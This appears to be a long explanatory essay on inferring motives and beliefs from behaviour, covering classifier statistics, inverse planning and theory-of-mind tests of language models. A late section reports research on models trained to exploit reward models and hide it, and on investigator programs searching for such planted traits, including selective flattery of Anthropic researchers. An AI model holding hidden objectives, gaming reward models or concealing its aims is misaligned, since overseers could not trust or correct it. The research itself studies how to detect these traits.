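The times-chance ratio is the most misleading of these, because even a perfect motivation classifier would score only 4 times chance. A classifier that was right about motivation every time and about moral category 45% of the time would have almost the same ratio for both. The comparison in bits also understates the motivation result, since there were only 2 bits to recover, but the share of information recovered corrects for that. The gap in bits still unknown is too unstable to be useful, because it depends on the tiny amount of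 information about motivation left to recover. If the motivation classifier recovered 1.97 bits instead of 1.95, the gap would grow to nearly 90-fold.

Motivation is easier to recognise in every row, so the choice of unit affects only the size of the multiple. The multiple means little without the figures behind it. "1.95 of 2.00 bits, against 0.52 of 3.17" is longer than "6.1-fold" but harder to misread. Vague wording can also mislead. At one point the paper says that the classifier recovers "less than a third" of the information about moral category, which is true, but the actual figure is 16.3% and the phrase suggests nearly twice that.

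The apparent size of an improvement also depends on the unit used to report it. When Starace and Soule filled more of the dungeon with moral dilemmas, an LSTM's accuracy on moral category rose from 19.2% to 23.0%. They report this as a gain of 3.8%, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, accuracy rose by 20%, and the LSTM's lead over chance rose by 47%, from 8.1 points to 11.9. They conclude that extra dilemmas bring only a modest improvement, which is fair if the goal is a reliable classifier, because 23.0% is still poor. But the 47% increase is quite a large effect for someone who wants to know whether dilemmas reveal anything about values.

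### Which moral category to quote

Recall also varies widely across the nine moral categories, which the average doesn't show. It is 59.4% for Chaotic Evil (5.3 times chance) and 23.2% for Lawful Neutral (2.1 times chance). An author could truthfully write that the classifier identifies "up to 59%" of characters or "as few as 23%".

Even for a single category, recall and precision can give different impressions of the same result. The classifier finds 33.9% of True Neutral characters (recall), which is about average, but only 23% of its True Neutral labels are right (precision). It gives that label in 16% of games, although only 11% of the characters are True Neutral.

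Averages over groups of categories also need checking. The paper gives an average recall of 29.2% for the three chaotic categories, but the individual figures of 30.0%, 28.1% and 59.4% average 39.2%. The misprint makes chaotic characters look harder to recognise than lawful ones, who average 33.6%, when they are somewhat easier. That advantage comes entirely from Chaotic Evil, at 59.4%. The macro-F1 of 0.338 is close to the overall accuracy, so no category is rare enough that failure on it would barely affect the accuracy figure.

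### Ratios with the wrong baseline

The ratios so far are correct, but a ratio can also be calculated from the wrong chance level. In their September 2025 paper on classifying player profiles, Starace and Soule reported 42% accuracy over the 16 profiles whose moral category has no neutral part, and called this 15 times chance. They divided by 1/36, the chance level for all 36 profiles. With 16 possible answers, the chance level is 1/16, so the accuracy was 6.7 times chance.

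A chance level of 1/36 would make sense only if the classifier could have chosen any of the 36 profiles. That task would have been harder, and the 42% result would have been more impressive. The chance level depends on how many answers the observer can choose from, and a report has to state that number because readers can't always work it out from the number of true classes.

The mistake matters most when someone compares results. With the right baseline, the ratio rose from 6.7 in 2025 to 12.2 in the final version. With the wrong baseline, the 2025 ratio was 15, so a reader would think that the classifiers had got worse. Neither comparison is fair, because the maximum possible ratio rose from 16 to 36 and the 16 profiles used in 2025 left out all the neutral characters. Chance-corrected accuracy is much less sensitive to the mistake. For the 2025 result, it is 0.38 with the right baseline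 and 0.40 with the wrong one.

The abstract of Starace's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Which Truths to Tell*, contains a related slip. It gives 49% accuracy for belief systems and describes this as an 18-fold improvement over random guessing. The 49% is for nine moral categories, where it is 4.4 times chance. The 18-fold figure is for 36 profiles, so it includes the factor of four from motivation. The sentence does not indicate that the two numbers belong to different tasks.

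### Three versions of the experiment

The 49% is also not the final result. Starace and Soule have published three sets of figures in about a year:

| | September 2025 | March 2026 | Final version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on moral category | 30.3% | 48.9% | 34.0% |
| Times chance over nine categories | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy on motivation | 74.8% | 98–100% | 98–100% |

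The dissertation is dated May 2026, so the same researcher published both the 49% and the 34% figures in the same year.

Much of the experiment changed between September and March. The first figures come from an earlier stage of the project, before the agents asked questions. In the two later versions, 81% of the dungeon's rooms contain dilemmas, up from 30%, and games last about 76 decisions on average, up from 22. The classifiers also changed, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the rise.

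The fall from 48.9% to 34.0% is harder to understand, because the two later versions start from almost the same games. The data that Starace and Soule deposited in March 2026 contain 17,411 games, and the final version begins with 17,400. What changed was the treatment of those games and the training:

- **Filtering.** The March deposit has a separately processed data set for each classifier. For the final version, Starace and Soule removed games from the development period, which left 13,153, and then dropped games that were too short for either classifier. Both classifiers now use the same games.
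- **Sample.** The final data set has 10,338 games, about 41% fewer than the original pool.
- **Training.** In March, the classifier for moral category learned through a curriculum of nine stages. In the final version, it learns all the categories at once.

The conclusion about staged training also reversed. The procedure that produced the 49% included the nine stages. In the final version's first comparison, direct training scored 29.3% on the test games and staged training scored 28.2%, which is no real difference. A variant that locked the early layers of the network in later stages scored 11.6%, with a macro-F1 of 0.023, about what a classifier would get by giving the same answer every time.

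The pattern across moral categories also changed. The dissertation gives 60 to 72% for evil characters and 18 to 60% for good ones. It calls the good characters nearly undetectable, although 60% is more than five times chance. In the final version, the ranges are 28 to 59% for evil characters and 26 to 36% for good ones. Chaotic Evil is still easy to recognise, but Neutral Evil (28.0%) is now harder to recognise than Lawful Good (35.9%).

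The cause of the fall is unknown. Sampling error can't explain a drop of 15 points, since even a test on 400 games would have an error bar of about 5 points. According to the final paper, reviewers asked for a confusion matrix covering whole profiles, which requires both classifiers to run on the same test games. That request may be why Starace and Soule merged the data sets, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell.

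There are several possible explanations, though no direct evidence for any of them. A classifier with fewer examples to learn from usually does worse. The development games might also have contained accidental clues. For example, if the designers had tried out certain moral categories mainly in one early build of the dungeon, the classifier could have identified the category by recognising the build. The training and test games might also have overlapped. The final paper specifies a single division of whole games, made before any training stage. If the March procedure had divided the games afresh at each of the nine stages, the classifier would have trained on some of the games in its final test.

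The obvious check is to change one thing at a time, by running the March procedure on the final data set and the final procedure on the March data. Outsiders can download the games but would have to rebuild the training procedure from its description, because Starace and Soule have withheld the code in case it helps people evade monitoring. Until someone does this, 34.0% is the better figure to use, because it comes from the version with stricter data handling and a full account of the test. But the result moved by 15 points with almost the same raw games, so it is weak evidence of any fixed limit on what behaviour reveals.

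### Two different error bars

Starace and Soule report a final accuracy of 34.0 ± 0.8%. The 0.8 is the standard deviation across three training runs, which all used the same training games and the same 1,559 test games. It therefore measures chance variation between training runs, but not how much accuracy would change with a different set of games.

The sampling error is about 2.4 points either way, three times the ± 0.8 from the three training runs. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 31.6% to 36.4%, which is 2.8 to 3.3 times chance over nine moral categories, or 11.4 to 13.1 times chance over 36 profiles. A reader who took ± 0.8 for the whole uncertainty would be far too confident. The ± 0.8 also isn't a 95% range for random variation between training runs, because three runs are too few to give one that narrow.

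Neither error bar accounts for the choice of classifier. In their last round of tuning, Starace and Soule compared eight combinations of settings, and two tied at 32.5% on the games set aside for choosing. They used macro-F1 on those games to break the tie, 0.323 to 0.317. The winner then scored 34.0% on the test games and the other scored 32.4%. They chose before looking at the test results, which is the proper procedure. But a difference of 0.006 in macro-F1 decided whether the headline result would be 34% or 32%, and the winner's lead may well be luck.

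### What a report should state

Someone who publishes a result of this kind can prevent most of these misreadings by stating:

- the answers the observer could choose from, how common each one was, and the chance level that follows from them
- the accuracy for each label separately, before any figure for a combination of labels
- the confusion matrix, in numbers of cases
- the information recovered in bits, next to the number of bits there were to recover
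- the number of independent agents or games in the test, with an error bar for sampling
- the spread between training runs, as a separate figure, with the number of runs
- how many classifiers or settings were compared, and on which data
- which cases were removed, how the rest were divided between training and testing, and what has changed since any earlier version

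## Experiments with people and language models as observers

The classifiers in the dungeon experiment learned from thousands of labelled games. People will often say what a stranger wants after watching him for only a few seconds, without any labelled examples. A language model asked about an unfamiliar agent is in a similar position, because its training covered many people but not that agent.

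*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) studied human observers with the food-truck scenes. Sixteen people watched 78 short animations of a student looking for lunch, with shading over the parts of the campus he couldn't see. The animations differed in the shape of the building, where the student started, which way he walked and whether there was a second truck. After each animation, they rated from 1 to 7 how much he liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the hidden parking spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

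### Inverse planning, step by step

Planning starts from beliefs and desires and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what someone did and works back:

1. List the candidate states of mind. In the 2011 model, each truck could be worth any of seven amounts to the student, from −20 to 100, which makes 343 sets of desires. The model combines these with a range of beliefs about the hidden spot.
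2. Work out what the student can see at each point, and update his beliefs to match.
3. Calculate how good each next step looks to him, given those beliefs and desires. Every step costs a little, so a detour has to offer a good enough chance of a better lunch. The student is only roughly rational, and follows the exp(β × payoff) rule from the mouse example.
4. Multiply the probabilities of his steps to find how likely the whole path is under each candidate.
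5. Apply Bayes' rule, as with the travellers, to find how probable each candidate is.

In a small worked example, a student can see the Korean truck from his office, and eating there is worth 6 to him. If his favourite is Mexican or Lebanese food, that truck is worth 10 and the other of those two is worth 2. If his favourite is Korean, both the others are worth 2. He is 80% sure which of the other two trucks is behind the building. The three possible favourites and two possible beliefs give six candidates, which the observer initially considers equally likely. The Korean truck is one step away. The student must take two steps to see behind the building, and from there the hidden truck is one step further and the Korean truck is three steps back.

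Going straight to the Korean truck is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Suppose he loves Mexican food and expects the Mexican truck. Going to look is then worth 0.8 × (10 − 1) + 0.2 × (6 − 3) − 2 = 5.8, so with β = 1 he looks 69% of the time. He finds the Lebanese truck. Eating there is worth 1 and going back to the Korean truck is worth 3, so he goes back 88% of the time. The whole path has probability 0.69 × 0.88, or 61%.

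| Favourite | Truck he expects | Goes to look | Then goes back | Whole path | Observer's probability after he looks | Observer's probability after he goes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 69% | 88% | 61% | 45% | 88% |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 5.7% | 88% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 69% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 45% | 0.2% |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 3.7% | 0.02% |
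| Korean | Mexican | 1.8% | 88% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Korean | Lebanese | 1.8% | 88% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

When the student goes to look, the observer becomes 90% sure that he expects to find his favourite truck, but can't tell which truck that is. When the student turns back, the observer becomes 95% sure that he likes Mexican food best and 90% sure that he expected the Mexican truck.

The evidence about his belief is indirect. By the time he turns back he has seen the Lebanese truck, so what he expected earlier no longer affects his choice. Turning back shows only that he doesn't want Lebanese food. The observer infers what he expected by combining that with the earlier detour, which made sense only if he expected something he liked. The inference also depends on which combinations of belief and desire the observer considers, since a strong enough craving would justify the detour even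 if he thought the food he wanted was unlikely to be there.

### Agreement between the model and people

Baker and colleagues measured the correlation between the model's answers and the viewers' average ratings, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, 2011 (54 scenes) | 0.90 | 0.76 |
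| Full model, 2017 (73 scenes) | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are (2017) | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing (2017) | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues only (2017) | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The 2017 figures probably come from a new analysis of the 2011 ratings rather than a replication. Both papers describe 17 participants, six of them women, with one man excluded because he misunderstood the instructions, and both start from 78 scenes. The 2011 analysis kept only the scenes in which the student finished his walk, because many viewers had found the interrupted ones confusing.

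These correlations measure agreement between the model and people, not accuracy, since the student on the screen has no true favourite food. If real students often strolled round the building for the exercise, the model and the viewers would wrongly agree that they craved Mexican food. Baker and colleagues raise a similar concern, suggesting that people may assume others act rationally even in situations where most of us plan badly. Five of the 78 scenes showed a long route that no belief or desire could justify. In the 2011 analysis, those scenes produced most of the largest disagreements between the model and the viewers, and the 2017 analysis leaves them out.

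The correlation of 0.91 for desires also overstates how well the model predicts ratings of individual scenes. The 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back, and viewers' ratings of desire hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues allowed for the type, the model's predictions for individual scenes had no detectable relation to the ratings (a correlation of 0.07). Belief ratings did vary with details of the scene, and the model's predictions followed them to some extent (0.28).

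The motion-cue formula in the last row of the table predicted the viewers' ratings of belief about as well as the full model did, though it contains no beliefs or desires. It adds up cues about whether the student moves towards one truck or another, with ten weights fitted to the ratings. This result is awkward for the theory, though Baker and colleagues reply that the formula's predictions fall into two clumps with little variation inside them. Still, the evidence that people do something like inverse planning comes more from the desire ratings, where the formula did much worse, than from the belief ratings.

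A second experiment in the 2017 paper comes closer to having a right answer. In it, 176 people were told that an agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and would search until he found the best cart that was open. They saw his path but not the carts, and had to judge where each cart was. If he looks north, then west, then returns north to eat, the most likely explanation is that the Burmese cart is in the north and the Afghan cart is in the west but closed. Because the viewers knew the agent's tastes and how he searched, the model's probabilities are close to what they ought to have concluded. The correlation between their judgments and the model's was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for motion cues. But the experiment did not test how well people infer an agent's desires, because they were told those at the start.

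In *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) set each agent's desires and expectations in advance, so they could check whether participants inferred them correctly. Participants saw the agent's emotional reactions instead of her movements. They correctly inferred her desires throughout. When she observed the outcome but did not cause it, their ability to infer her beliefs depended on whether they saw her react only to the actual outcome or to both the expected and actual outcomes.

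### Adding a language model to inverse planning

Inverse planning requires someone to write down every candidate state of mind and every possible action, which is feasible for three trucks but not for ordinary life. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) instead uses a language model to propose hypotheses about what an agent prefers and to estimate how likely each action would be if each hypothesis were true. An ordinary program then applies Bayes' rule.

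Their main test resembles the food-truck scenario. An agent passes a Chinese restaurant and heads towards a Japanese one, then turns round and eats at the Chinese one. In one version the Japanese restaurant turns out to be closed, so the agent probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese second. In the other it is open, and turning round suggests weak or random preferences. Every method used the same list of 20 hypotheses, written by GPT-4o, so an observer with no information would give each a probability of 5%.

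| Method (all using GPT-4o) | Closed: probability on "Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican" | Open: probability on three hypotheses of weak preference |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 5% | 15% |
| Inverse planning | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| Reasoning step by step in one answer | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Direct answer | 1.2% | 12.6% |

ReAct and Reflexion are established methods for making a language model reason or review its work in rounds. Both increased the model's confidence that the agent liked Chinese food best, presumably because the agent ended up eating at the Chinese restaurant. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, the model's direct answer was worse than a uniform guess. Relative to that guess, a log score gives a loss of about 2.1 bits for assigning 1.2% to the best hypothesis, and a gain of 3.3 out of a possible 4.3 bits for assigning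 it 48.4%.

The 5% baseline is rough because some of the hypotheses overlap. Under one, the agent chooses at random, and under another, it isn't picky and will take whatever is convenient. The agent had no tastes of its own to check, so the answer counted as right is the one that a rational analysis of the path supports. Gelpí and colleagues also used a rational standard in a larger test with ten paths and seven language models, where they compared each method with an ideal Bayesian calculation. Correlations with that calculation ranged from 0.55 to 0.96 for inverse planning and from −0.15 to 0.22 for direct answers. The calculation assumes that the agent starts out 95% sure each restaurant is open, so these scores measure how well a method infers preferences, not beliefs.

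One small demonstration does have a ground truth, because a language model played Alice, a colleague whose assigned tastes included Thai and Indian food. At three of her four lunches, circumstances limited her choice. In a small town, for instance, there was only fast food and coffee. Inverse planning gave the Thai and Indian hypotheses a combined probability of 37%, compared with 10% for a uniform guess. A direct answer gave them less than 5% and mostly favoured cheap or plain food, which is what Alice had been eating. This is a single story, but it clearly shows the mistake of inferring someone's tastes from choices made with few alternatives.

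Gelpí and colleagues also used 300 published test questions about people searching an apartment for something. Inverse planning with GPT-4 identified the person's goal 67.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for human participants. When the person in the story held a false belief, the combined method's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 46.6%, while human accuracy fell from 85.8% to 76.7%. On questions where the person's belief changed along the way, GPT-4 alone scored 2.7%. Random guessing would score higher on questions with fewer than 37 possible answers, so GPT-4 was systematically misled, much like observer C.

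### Predicting actions without inferring motives

Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, offer a possible explanation for why a language model does so badly when asked directly, even though it supplies good estimates to an inverse planner. They asked GPT-4o what a character in a simple story would do, given each possible combination of his beliefs and desires. Applying Bayes' rule to those answers gives the inferences GPT-4o should make from his actions to his beliefs and desires, if it always used the same assumptions about how people choose. They then asked GPT-4o for those inferences directly.

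In a story about a film festival, GPT-4o's direct inferences about desires had a correlation of 0.57 with the calculated ones. For beliefs the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. In a logically equivalent story about fruit in a box and a basket, neither correlation was positive. So GPT-4o could make sensible predictions about behaviour without using them to infer desires and beliefs, and an inverse planner may help just by making the inferences match the predictions. The test measures coherence rather than accuracy, so an observer could do well on it and still be wrong. It covered only one language model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

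*Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar split with human players. Several language models predicted people's choices in the Social Prediction Game, where choices reflect motives such as greed and aversion to risk. The best models were nearly as accurate as people. But people base their predictions on a player's motives, while the models missed the statistical patterns in a player's choices and did not improve over the rounds. When the models then saw the same player in a different game, the Inspection Game, they failed to recognise the player's motives or apply what they had already observed.

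An observer that knows how people in general respond to a given choice, but learns nothing about the individual, would be expected to show near-human accuracy with no improvement. It would do well on any test that scores only predictions in a familiar game. Transfer to a second game is a better test of whether it has inferred a motive, because a greedy player should still be greedy when the rules change. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that language models may lack reasoning capabilities, but these results can be explained without that claim. A language model might reason well and still give too little weight to past rounds, which an inverse planner could help correct.

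### Following beliefs through a conversation

In all these tests the observer has a short list of possible answers or a simple game. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* used something closer to ordinary life, recordings of two-person teams searching a building for coloured boxes. In each team, a director with an incomplete map guided a searcher through the rooms by voice. For each of 1,142 utterances in six dialogues, three language models and a pair of human annotators used only the transcript to write down what each teammate believed, wanted and had committed to. Another pair of annotators did the same with video from the searcher's head camera, and their version served as the ground truth.

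A language model then compared the versions and counted discrepancies. Adding up the counts for the six dialogues gives:

| Type of discrepancy | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two teammates hold opposing beliefs | 181 | 931 | 813 | 958 |
| Something is missing | 394 | 930 | 1 | 383 |
| An addition that the video neither confirms nor contradicts | 645 | 1,510 | 446 | 233 |
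| A false belief | 18 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 1,238 | 3,396 | 1,265 | 1,577 |
| Per utterance | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Two of the language models did better than the people on these totals, but the comparison is unreliable because each language model judged its own work, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged the people's. When Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the verdicts for the first dialogue by hand, o3-mini's verdicts on its own work were right 88% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on the human annotations were right only 52% of the time. Nearly half of the "errors" attributed to people in that dialogue were therefore not errors. The check covered only discrepancies that a judge reported, so it can't show how many the judges missed.

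The first category is also a doubtful measure of error, because a director with a faulty map and a searcher in the building will sometimes really disagree about where a box is. There is also no chance level, since nobody can say how many discrepancies a blind guesser would produce in free-form notes. The third row does stand out. People added far fewer beliefs and goals that nothing in the video supported, and the judges' mistakes can't easily explain so wide a gap.

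### Whether factual beliefs are harder to infer than motivations

Several of these results suggest that beliefs are harder to infer from behaviour than desires are. The food-truck model's inferences matched people's less closely for beliefs than for desires, Wu and colleagues' participants needed more evidence to infer beliefs, and GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs were less coherent. Baker and colleagues gave a plausible reason in 2011. Someone who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows so directly what she thinks is in it. They add that infants can infer goals by five months, but children reliably understand other people's beliefs only at about four years.

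The comparisons are not quite fair, though, because the food-truck viewers only had to judge what the student expected in a place he couldn't see. Nobody asked them whether he believed the Korean truck was outside his office, which they would all have got right because they could see that he saw it. Beliefs might prove easier to infer than tastes if viewers were asked about both kinds of belief. The ranking also depends on the model, since the motion-cue formula predicted ratings of belief better than ratings of desire.

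In the fruit and film stories, the character makes one choice between two options, which can reveal at most 1 bit of information. There are three possible sets of desires (1.58 bits) and nine possible sets of beliefs (3.17 bits). Even a perfect observer could therefore use the choice to remove at most 63% of the uncertainty about desires and 32% of the uncertainty about beliefs.

These results also do not support the gap between motivation and moral category in the dungeon experiment, although both findings can be summed up as "beliefs are harder". Factual beliefs are hard to infer because they affect what someone does only in combination with a desire, whereas moral categories were hard to infer at least partly because different outlooks recommended the same choice.

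A fair test would use agents with known desires and known factual beliefs, offer equally many possible answers about each, and report both results in bits. This is practical in a simulation, but real people's beliefs are hard to establish. Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, infer what residents believed during disasters, such as "my home is in danger", from what they saw and did. Nobody recorded those beliefs as they formed, so the inferences are checked against what residents later reported, and someone who fled a fire may no longer remember exactly how likely she thought it was to reach her house.

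## Experiments on language models' own objectives and beliefs

The characters in the dungeon wanted gold because their instructions included that goal. A language model may also have aims and beliefs from its training, even when nobody has asked it to play a part. To study these, researchers can plant an objective in a model and ask someone else to find it, look for a belief that explains many of the model's answers, or create a situation in which two possible motives would lead to different actions.

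### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. They used invented research reports about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained the model not to admit what it was doing. Someone who found chocolate in a soup recipe would notice something odd, but couldn't tell from the recipe whether the model had a bad habit or was trying to please a reward model.

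Sheshadri and colleagues recount that four teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was. The three that found it could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. Four teams are too few to show how much this access helps, and the fourth team lacked both kinds, so its failure doesn't show which kind mattered. Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, mention teams that identified the objective from patterns of activity inside the model. A team that came across the invented reports in the training data would have been reading about the objective rather than inferring it from behaviour.

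Such games are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't search for it again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a program based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate their 56 models with planted traits. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each attempt, it wrote about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before making its ten guesses.

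| What the program could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many beginnings of documents for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose first words are already chosen | 51.6% |
| Summaries of standard safety tests | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

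The three best tools use only what the model writes, so behaviour can reveal much more than an ordinary conversation does. These tools needed varied prompts, and each used a second language model to write a large batch of them. When the investigator had to think of the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than conversation, at 34.5 to 35.0%.

The 58.0% success rate is an average over models that varied widely in difficulty. Half of them had learned their trait from documents describing it, and the best tool succeeded on those about 85% of the time. The other half had learned from example conversations, and the same tool's average on them works out to about 31%. A model trained on documents about its own trait may well reproduce some of that text when it continues a new document, which helps an investigator. But an AI agent that acquired its aims in some other way might have no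 such text to reproduce.

Some traits were also easier to detect than others. In ordinary conversation, the program identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When given summaries of safety tests, it identified the deference in 41 attempts and the concern for animals in 37. It had relied on the summaries and questioned the models less.

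One trait was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and to treat everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this trait, because the investigator had no reason to claim to work there. But when the models wrote the user's next message, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated researchers from different companies. On the two versions with weaker training against confession, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one and 14 of 16 on the other.

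Some failures occurred because the investigator misinterpreted the available evidence. For example, one model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the test summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. These success rates are therefore lower bounds on how much the behaviour reveals.

The rates are also less precise than they would be if the 896 attempts were independent. The attempts were made on only 56 models, so the error bar on 35.5% could be as much as 12 or 13 percentage points instead of 3. Comparisons between tools are more reliable, because every tool was tested on the same models.

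### Whether the planted trait is really there

An investigator can't find a trait that the model hardly ever shows. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check for this on 13 models from a second set that Sheshadri and colleagues built on a smaller language model, Qwen 3 14B. A model passed if it showed its trait in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to bring the trait out, and if that rate was more than 20 percentage points above the original model's, even at the lower end of the error bar. Only seven of the 13 passed.

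This test is stricter than the one Sheshadri and colleagues used, which required only that each model show its trait more strongly than before training. If some models in the main set would also fail the stricter test, the investigator's success rate is low partly because training planted their traits only weakly.

Conversely, training can leave clues that have nothing to do with the trait. In one group of models, about 11% of the training examples contained the user's next message where the model's reply should have been, so the models sometimes carried on both sides of a conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this fault, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. They also warn that training on a single narrow trait changes a small, recognisable part of a model, which may make the trait easier to find than one that emerged gradually. Szablewski and colleagues raise the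 same doubt about methods that examine a model's internals, because good results on such models may be due more to how the models were trained than to the methods.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model with a planted trait should also keep its general abilities and natural way of writing. Earlier studies routinely measured how often a model showed its trait but seldom checked whether it could still hold an ordinary conversation. If a model has become strange in general, an investigator might notice and use that strangeness as a starting point, which would not help with a model that seemed normal.

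### The chance level for a free answer

The success rates still need a baseline. The investigator did not have a list of the 14 traits, which would have made the task much easier, so chance levels calculated from that list are not the right baseline for the best tool's 58.0%. An investigator who had the list would include the right trait 71% of the time by naming ten at random, and 7% of the time by naming one.

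A better baseline comes from scoring guesses that can't be based on the trait. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested a model with no planted trait in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. A judge wrongly found signs of 12 of the 14 traits in at most 1.5% of the model's answers, and of the other two in up to 16.5%. These rates are for single answers, and an investigator who makes ten guesses is more likely to get a match by luck. If each guess had an independent 1.5% chance of matching, at least one of ten would match 14% of the time, and with a 16.5% chance per guess, 84% of the time. Real guesses aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show that a single baseline for all the traits could be badly wrong.

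Sheshadri and colleagues could estimate the chance level from attempts they already have. They could take the ten guesses about one model and ask the judge whether any of them matches the trait of another, then repeat this for all pairs of models with different traits. Any match would occur only because investigators often guess that trait or because the judge accepts loose matches. Shuffling the labels to estimate the bias in mutual information uses the same idea.

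Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring improvement. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores a tool by how much better predictors do with it than without it. By that standard, the best tool in the table improves on ordinary conversation by 22.5 percentage points. This is a fair way to compare tools, but it doesn't show how much of the original 35.5% came from luck.

The success rates also don't show how often the investigator is wrong. Its instructions state that the model has a planted trait and encourage close to ten distinct guesses, so an attempt can count as successful even if nine guesses are false. The success rate is therefore a kind of recall, and the precision may be under 10%. To judge whether a model has a hidden objective at all, one would also need to know how often the investigator reports one in a model that has none.

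### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder studied models in which nobody had planted beliefs, so they could test an inferred belief only by how well it predicted a model's other answers.

Each case has an unknown that is either true or false. In one set of 500 cases, the unknown is whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it is whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it is whether one group in a social science experiment had a higher average result than another. A language model receives each case in 16 separate prompts. Three ask how likely the event is, and one asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve ask for a decision and state what is at stake.

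Those twelve prompts present four sets of stakes in three equivalent ways. For one set of stakes, the model must recommend screening in the first version if the chance of disease is at least 10%. In the second, it is offered a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, which is worth taking if the chance is at least 10% because 9 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.9. In the third, missing a case counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary test. A model that believes the chance is 30% and follows the instructions should say yes to all three.

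Smolin and Wilder represent the model's belief about each case by one number, z, between 0 and 1. They assume that the probabilities it states are scattered around z, and that for each decision

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Each prompt has its own a and b, and b must be positive, so a stronger belief can only make "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when the log-odds of z is −a/b. If a is 2.2 and b is 1, this happens at z = 10%. The change is gradual, and the model says "yes" in 32% of answers at z = 5% and 79% at z = 30%. If a is 8.8 and b is 4, the midpoint is still z = 10%, but the change is much sharper, with "yes" in 5% of answers at z = 5% and over 99% at z = 30%.

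The test has three steps:

1. Estimate a and b for each prompt, and how much the stated probabilities vary, from the model's answers to most of the cases.
2. For each of the remaining cases, infer z from some of the answers, such as the three about likelihood.
3. Use z to predict the other answers, and compare the predictions with what the model really said.

The experiment covered nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Two scores measured how well the predictions matched the models' answers. The concordance index is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for, and always predicting the average answer gives about zero. The most capable models had concordance indices of 0.8 to 0.95 and R² values of 60 to 90%. The weaker ones scored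 much lower.

For the most capable models, predictions also remained accurate for a subject area or a way of presenting the stakes that had not been used in the estimates. Adding a second number for each case did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted over 90% as well as z inferred from all the other answers, so an observer could learn nearly as much by asking the model for a probability.

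### What the number represents

A number that predicts behaviour isn't automatically a belief. Wilder himself writes in an essay that a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything. He wants behaviour to be predictable in the way a roughly rational agent's would be. This avoids the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found with motives by making a similar assumption about what counts as reasonable, such as the requirement that b be positive.

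Even so, beliefs and preferences are hard to separate. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 30% but declines a bet that is worth taking if the risk is at least 10%. It may believe the risk is 30% and dislike betting, or it may believe the risk is 5% and exaggerate when asked for a number. Smolin and Wilder tie z to the stated probabilities, so their method favours the first explanation by design. Some of the weaker models needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. The patient was the same, so the difference probably came from how the models responded to bets and not from what they believed about the patient. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

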